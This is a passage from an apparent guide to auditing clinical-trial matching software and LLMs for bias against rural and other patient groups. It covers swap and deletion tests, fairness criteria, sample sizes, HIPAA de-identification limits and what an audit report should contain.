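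The direction of the flips shows the disadvantage. In 1,000 such pairs, the model would flag only the city version about 180 times and only the rural version about 80 times. Auditors should therefore count flips in each direction, or run each version many times and compare the averages, as *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* did.

Young and Matthews found that direction matters in practice too. All five of their models exceeded the 5% threshold, with flip rates from 9.9% to 43.8%. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate but leaned only slightly in one direction, against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave women the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as it did men.

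Auditors should also vary patient characteristics other than race and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) describes an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, age, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. The audit covered triage, but its result for homelessness fits the finding that homelessness had the largest effect on trial screening.

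If a swap test reveals bias, a hospital can try removing the swapped detail from the model's input. Removing name, age and gender cut the flip rate of Gemini-3-Flash from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the same as its background rate. A trial matcher usually needs age and sex to judge eligibility, but it seldom needs a home address. The hospital could leave the address out of that step and use it only to find nearby trials.

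### Deleting part of a record

A matcher can pass every swap test and still miss patients whose records are incomplete. To measure how often this happens, auditors can take complete records of patients whom experts have judged eligible and delete what a patient treated at several hospitals would probably lack, such as outside pathology reports or older notes. The patients are still eligible, so if the matcher flagged a patient before the deletion but not after, the deletion caused the miss. The deletion test of TrialGPT 2.0 didn't report how many patients were missed this way.

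Suppose a matcher flags 95% of eligible patients with complete records and 75% after the deletions. The auditors can weight these results by the share of incomplete records in each group. In the asthma study by Juhn and colleagues, 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off children had incomplete records. With those shares, the matcher's sensitivity would be 86.8% for the poorer group and 90.2% for the better-off group.

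This is only a forecast, and it depends on reproducing the gaps in real records, which tend to cluster. Missing data may also be only part of the problem. Juhn and colleagues' model had an error rate 1.35 times as high for the poorest children, which *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* attributes only partly to missing data.

### Following patients after the flag

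Once a hospital starts using a matcher, it can count how many patients in each group pass each step from being flagged to enrolling, and so estimate the later probabilities in the chain. *Behind the Numbers*, a study of recruitment for a trial in cancer survivors, counted how many people were reached by phone, screened, found eligible and enrolled with consent. It linked home addresses to rural-urban commuting codes to compare rural and urban survivors at each step.

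An audit that examines only one step of recruitment can be misleading. *Engagement and Retention in Precision Public Health* followed 10,686 patients whom recruiters had reached for two trials. Those who lived farther from the study site were 0.72 times as likely to complete screening, but among patients who completed it, the more distant ones were 1.11 times as likely to be eligible. An auditor who started with completed screenings would conclude that distance was a slight advantage. Over both steps, distant patients were 0.80 times as likely to be found eligible (0.72 × 1.11).

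Auditors also have to decide whom to count at each step. *Behind the Numbers* left 23 people who didn't speak English out of its screening figures because recruiters hadn't offered them screening. That is reasonable for a study of who accepts an offer, but an audit of access should count them as people the process excluded.

Some potential participants are lost in conversations with clinicians, where the software plays no part. *Predicting therapeutic clinical trial enrollment for adult patients*, a study of people with brain tumors, found that clinicians discussed fewer trials with women, minorities and patients who preferred a language other than English. A hospital can detect this only if it records which trials staff discuss with each patient. *Barriers to Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trial Enrollment in Frontline Large B-Cell Lymphoma* shows that detailed records are feasible. A Seattle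 cancer center assigned a research nurse to prescreen every referred patient, and the researchers then took distance, insurance, neighborhood disadvantage and need for an interpreter from the medical records.

Tracking comes closest to measuring what matters to patients, but it covers only those the system has flagged. A hospital should also keep reviewing a random sample of unflagged charts, especially after the vendor updates the model.

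### Equal in what sense?

Suppose an audit finds that a matcher flags 16% of urban patients and 12.8% of rural ones. Whether this is unfair depends on what should be equal, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Equal selection rates:** the matcher flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal sensitivity:** it flags the same share of *eligible* patients in each group.
- **Equal calibration:** a score means the same thing in each group, so that if 70% of urban patients with a certain score are eligible, 70% of rural patients with that score are too. For a yes-or-no flag, the closest equivalent is that the same share of flags is correct.

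A simple identity connects them:

**share flagged = share eligible × sensitivity ÷ share of flags that are correct**

Both sides count the same people, because a correct flag is a flag on an eligible patient. If the share of eligible patients differs between groups, at least one of the other three quantities must differ too. In the table, 100 of 1,000 urban patients and 80 of 1,000 rural patients are eligible.

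| Matcher's results | Flagged | Correct flags | Selection rate | Sensitivity | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 160 | 80 | 16% | 80% | 50% |
| Rural, with unequal selection | 128 | 64 | **12.8%** | 80% | 50% |
| Rural, with unequal correctness | 160 | 64 | 16% | 80% | **40%** |
| Rural, with unequal sensitivity | 160 | 80 | 16% | **100%** | 50% |

No rural row matches the urban row on all three measures, and better software couldn't change that. Young and Matthews cite a more general proof by Chouldechova that such criteria conflict whenever the outcome is more common in one group than another. They also found that DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings were well calibrated by gender when compared with later hospital admissions, even though the model was biased against women in the swap test.

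*The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing between such measures a policy decision. Equal sensitivity is usually the best measure for trial matching, because an eligible patient whom the software misses loses the chance to join. But false alarms matter too, because if more of the flags for rural patients are wrong, rural clinics will waste more staff time and some patients will drive a long way for nothing.

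Equal selection rates are the weakest of the three, but they are popular because they don't require establishing who is eligible. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Clinical Trial Recruitment in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, for instance, compared an AI system with a search of health records. The AI shortlisted 1,817 patients, of whom 2.5% were Black, compared with 1.6% of the 1,729 from the records search. This is useful evidence that the AI didn't make the shortlist less diverse, but it doesn't show how many eligible Black patients either method missed.

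The conflict is often small in practice. If 10% of urban patients and 9.5% of rural patients are eligible, a matcher can come close to equality on all three measures. Yin and colleagues describe FairPM, a matcher that used race and gender data to reduce the gaps in both selection rates and sensitivity, with only slightly lower accuracy.

### How many charts?

Small audits can easily miss large gaps between patient groups. If a matcher flags 18 of 20 eligible urban patients and 14 of 20 eligible rural ones, its sensitivity is 90% for urban patients and 70% for rural patients. But if the matcher were equally sensitive for both groups, a gap at least this large would still occur about 24% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant.

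Suppose auditors want to be able to tell a sensitivity of 90% from one of 80%. They use the usual 5% significance level and want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The number of eligible patients they need in each group is:

**n = (1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities and *p* is their average, 0.85. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The result is (0.99 + 0.42)² ÷ 0.1², or about 199 eligible patients per group. Telling 90% from 85% would require 686 per group.

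Finding the eligible patients is the hard part. If 5% of patients are eligible and 10% are rural, only 1 chart in 200 belongs to an eligible rural patient. The auditors would have to draw about 40,000 charts at random to find 199 such patients. They would need far fewer charts if they drew equal numbers from rural and urban patients.

| Sample | Rural charts | Urban charts | Total | Eligible rural | Eligible urban |
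|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,980 | 35,820 | 39,800 | 199 | 1,791 |
| Equal numbers | 3,980 | 3,980 | 7,960 | 199 | 199 |

Oversampling rural patients cuts the number of charts auditors must read by 80%. The extra urban patients in a random sample add some precision, so the auditors could stop before 39,800 charts, but they would still read far more than with oversampling. To estimate sensitivity for the whole hospital from the oversampled charts, they would have to weight the urban result nine times as heavily as the rural one. This would give 89%, while a simple average of the two groups gives 85%.

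Reviewing even 7,960 charts would take about 4,900 hours at the 37 minutes per chart that staff took in Parikh's study, or roughly two and a half years of one person's work. The actual time is probably much shorter, because a reviewer can often reject a patient after reading one line.

Reviewing every flagged chart but only a few of the others saves less work than it seems to. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the matcher would flag about 540 of the 3,980 rural charts and miss about 40 eligible patients among the other 3,440. A check of 200 unflagged charts would find only two or three of those patients, which is why Cleveland Clinic's similar check left so much uncertainty about how many patients its software had missed.

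Auditors might also read only charts with the right diagnosis code. That raises the share of eligible patients in the sample but leaves out people whose diagnosis appears only in a note, the ones a matcher is most likely to miss.

Several hospitals could audit a system together, though the combined result might not hold for each of them. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested models that predict which patients will return to the hospital and found large differences in bias between hospitals. A small rural hospital may never have enough eligible patients for a precise audit of its own, but it could still use swap and deletion tests, which can reuse the same records many times.

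### When privacy rules remove the location

Auditors can't compare rural and urban patients without knowing where patients live. Hospitals have this information but may remove it before sharing records with a vendor or university. The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts the sharing of identifiable health records, and guidance from HHS, the US health department, explains two ways to de-identify them.

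Hospitals usually de-identify patient records by a method called safe harbor, which requires removing 18 kinds of identifiers, including every geographic unit smaller than a state. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in all the ZIP codes that share them. Otherwise it must replace them with 000. Based on the 2000 census, this applied to 17 prefixes, including four in Wyoming and three in New Mexico.

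The first three digits of a ZIP code are seldom enough for an audit of access. A single three-digit area can include both a city and farms an hour away, so auditors can't assign commuting codes or calculate drive times. For the most thinly populated areas, auditors don't receive even those three digits.

The rule exists because records without names can still be traced to individuals. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* (Krzyzanowski and Manson, 2022) describes how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought a voter list for $20 in the 1990s, matched it with supposedly anonymous hospital data, and mailed the governor of Massachusetts his own medical records. According to HHS, the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of Americans, while the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit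 ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%. A rural patient with a rare disease would be particularly easy to identify.

Auditors have at least three ways around the problem:

1. **Audit inside the hospital.** Its staff can calculate drive times from full addresses and share only the totals for each group.
2. **Use a limited data set.** As *A Summary of the Proposed HIPAA Regulations Implementing HITECH* explains, a hospital can share records that keep the town, state and ZIP code for research or its own operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement.
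3. **Get an expert determination.** This is HIPAA's other way to de-identify records. A qualified expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which could allow a record to say "more than 60 minutes from a site" in place of a ZIP code.

Krzyzanowski and Manson report that hospitals and researchers seldom use expert determination, partly because the requirements are vague and put a lot of pressure on the expert. For most audits, it would be simpler to add the drive time and commuting code inside the hospital and share the rest as a limited data set.

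### Who runs audits now

Many US hospitals check their predictive models for bias, but little is known about how well they do it. A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* by Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of hospitals in the study used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias.

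Headlines based on the 44% figure, saying that fewer than half of hospitals check for bias, are probably too pessimistic. ASTP (2025), the health department's technology office, published figures from what appears to be the same survey. In 2023, 44% of hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them for bias, and another 29% had checked some. By 2024, the share that had checked all or most had risen to 57%.

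Hospitals reported these figures themselves and could count anything from a full audit to a quick look at a vendor's brochure as a check. ASTP's list of uses doesn't include trial matching, so the survey doesn't show how many hospitals have checked a matching system.

Audits also seem to be less common at rural hospitals. ASTP found that 56% of rural hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 81% of urban ones, and that urban hospitals and those in larger systems were more likely to evaluate it. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing was more common at hospitals that had higher margins or built their own tools. A rural hospital that buys a matching system is therefore likely to rely on tests that others ran on different patients.

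*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how UC Davis Health, which serves 160,000 patients in 33 California counties, carefully audited a model that predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits. The audit compared the model's predictions with actual admissions and visits over the next year, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighborhood disadvantage. A trial-matching system is harder to audit this way because emergency visits are already in the record, but someone has to read a patient's chart to determine whether they were eligible for a trial.

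Published frameworks can help with planning an audit. The five steps in Templin and colleagues' 2025 framework for evaluating bias in medical LLMs include consulting the people affected, fitting the model to the local patient population and testing it on realistic clinical cases. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from an industry and health-system coalition, lists measures for clinical-trial AI and when to use them. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024) offers ways to find harmful answers from LLMs, but according to the paper, it can't establish whether using a system leads to equitable health outcomes.

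No published audit of a deployed trial matcher appears to report sensitivity by rurality. Ghosh and colleagues describe the measurement of bias in LLM trial matching as "limited to non-existent". The closest studies compare patients by race, ethnicity, language or income, and most don't measure how many eligible people the software missed in each group.

### What an audit report should contain

Blom and Pani propose a six-item checklist for AI in clinical trials. Under the checklist, developers should, among other things, document updates to the model, report the groups for which it most often gives no result, and let qualified outsiders reproduce the audit. The table adds the items an audit of rural access would need, with example entries for an invented hospital.

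| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the matcher flag eligible rural patients as often as eligible urban ones? |
| Software | Model version, instructions, matching policy, list of trials and test dates |
| Groups | Rural means commuting codes 4 to 10 at the patient's home address |
| Threshold, set in advance | A gap of 10 points or more requires a fix before further use |
| Sample | 3,980 rural and 3,980 urban charts, drawn at random and including unflagged patients |
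| Expert review | Two reviewers who can't see the software's answers, and a third for disagreements |
| Sensitivity | Urban 179 of 199 (90%), rural 159 of 199 (80%); gap of 10 points, 95% confidence interval 3 to 17 |
| Other results by group | False alarms, "not enough information" answers, and results of swap and deletion tests |
| Steps before and after | Share within an hour of a site, then numbers contacted, offered a trial, consenting and enrolled |
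| Response | Who will fix the problem, by what date, and when the hospital will repeat the audit |
| Interests | Who paid for the audit and whether they sell the software |

The confidence interval matters as much as the gap. This hospital can be fairly sure that its matcher does worse for rural patients, but the true gap could be as small as 3 points or as large as 17. If it had reviewed a tenth as many charts, the interval around the same 10-point gap would have run from about −12 to 32, too wide for the report to call the matcher fair or unfair.
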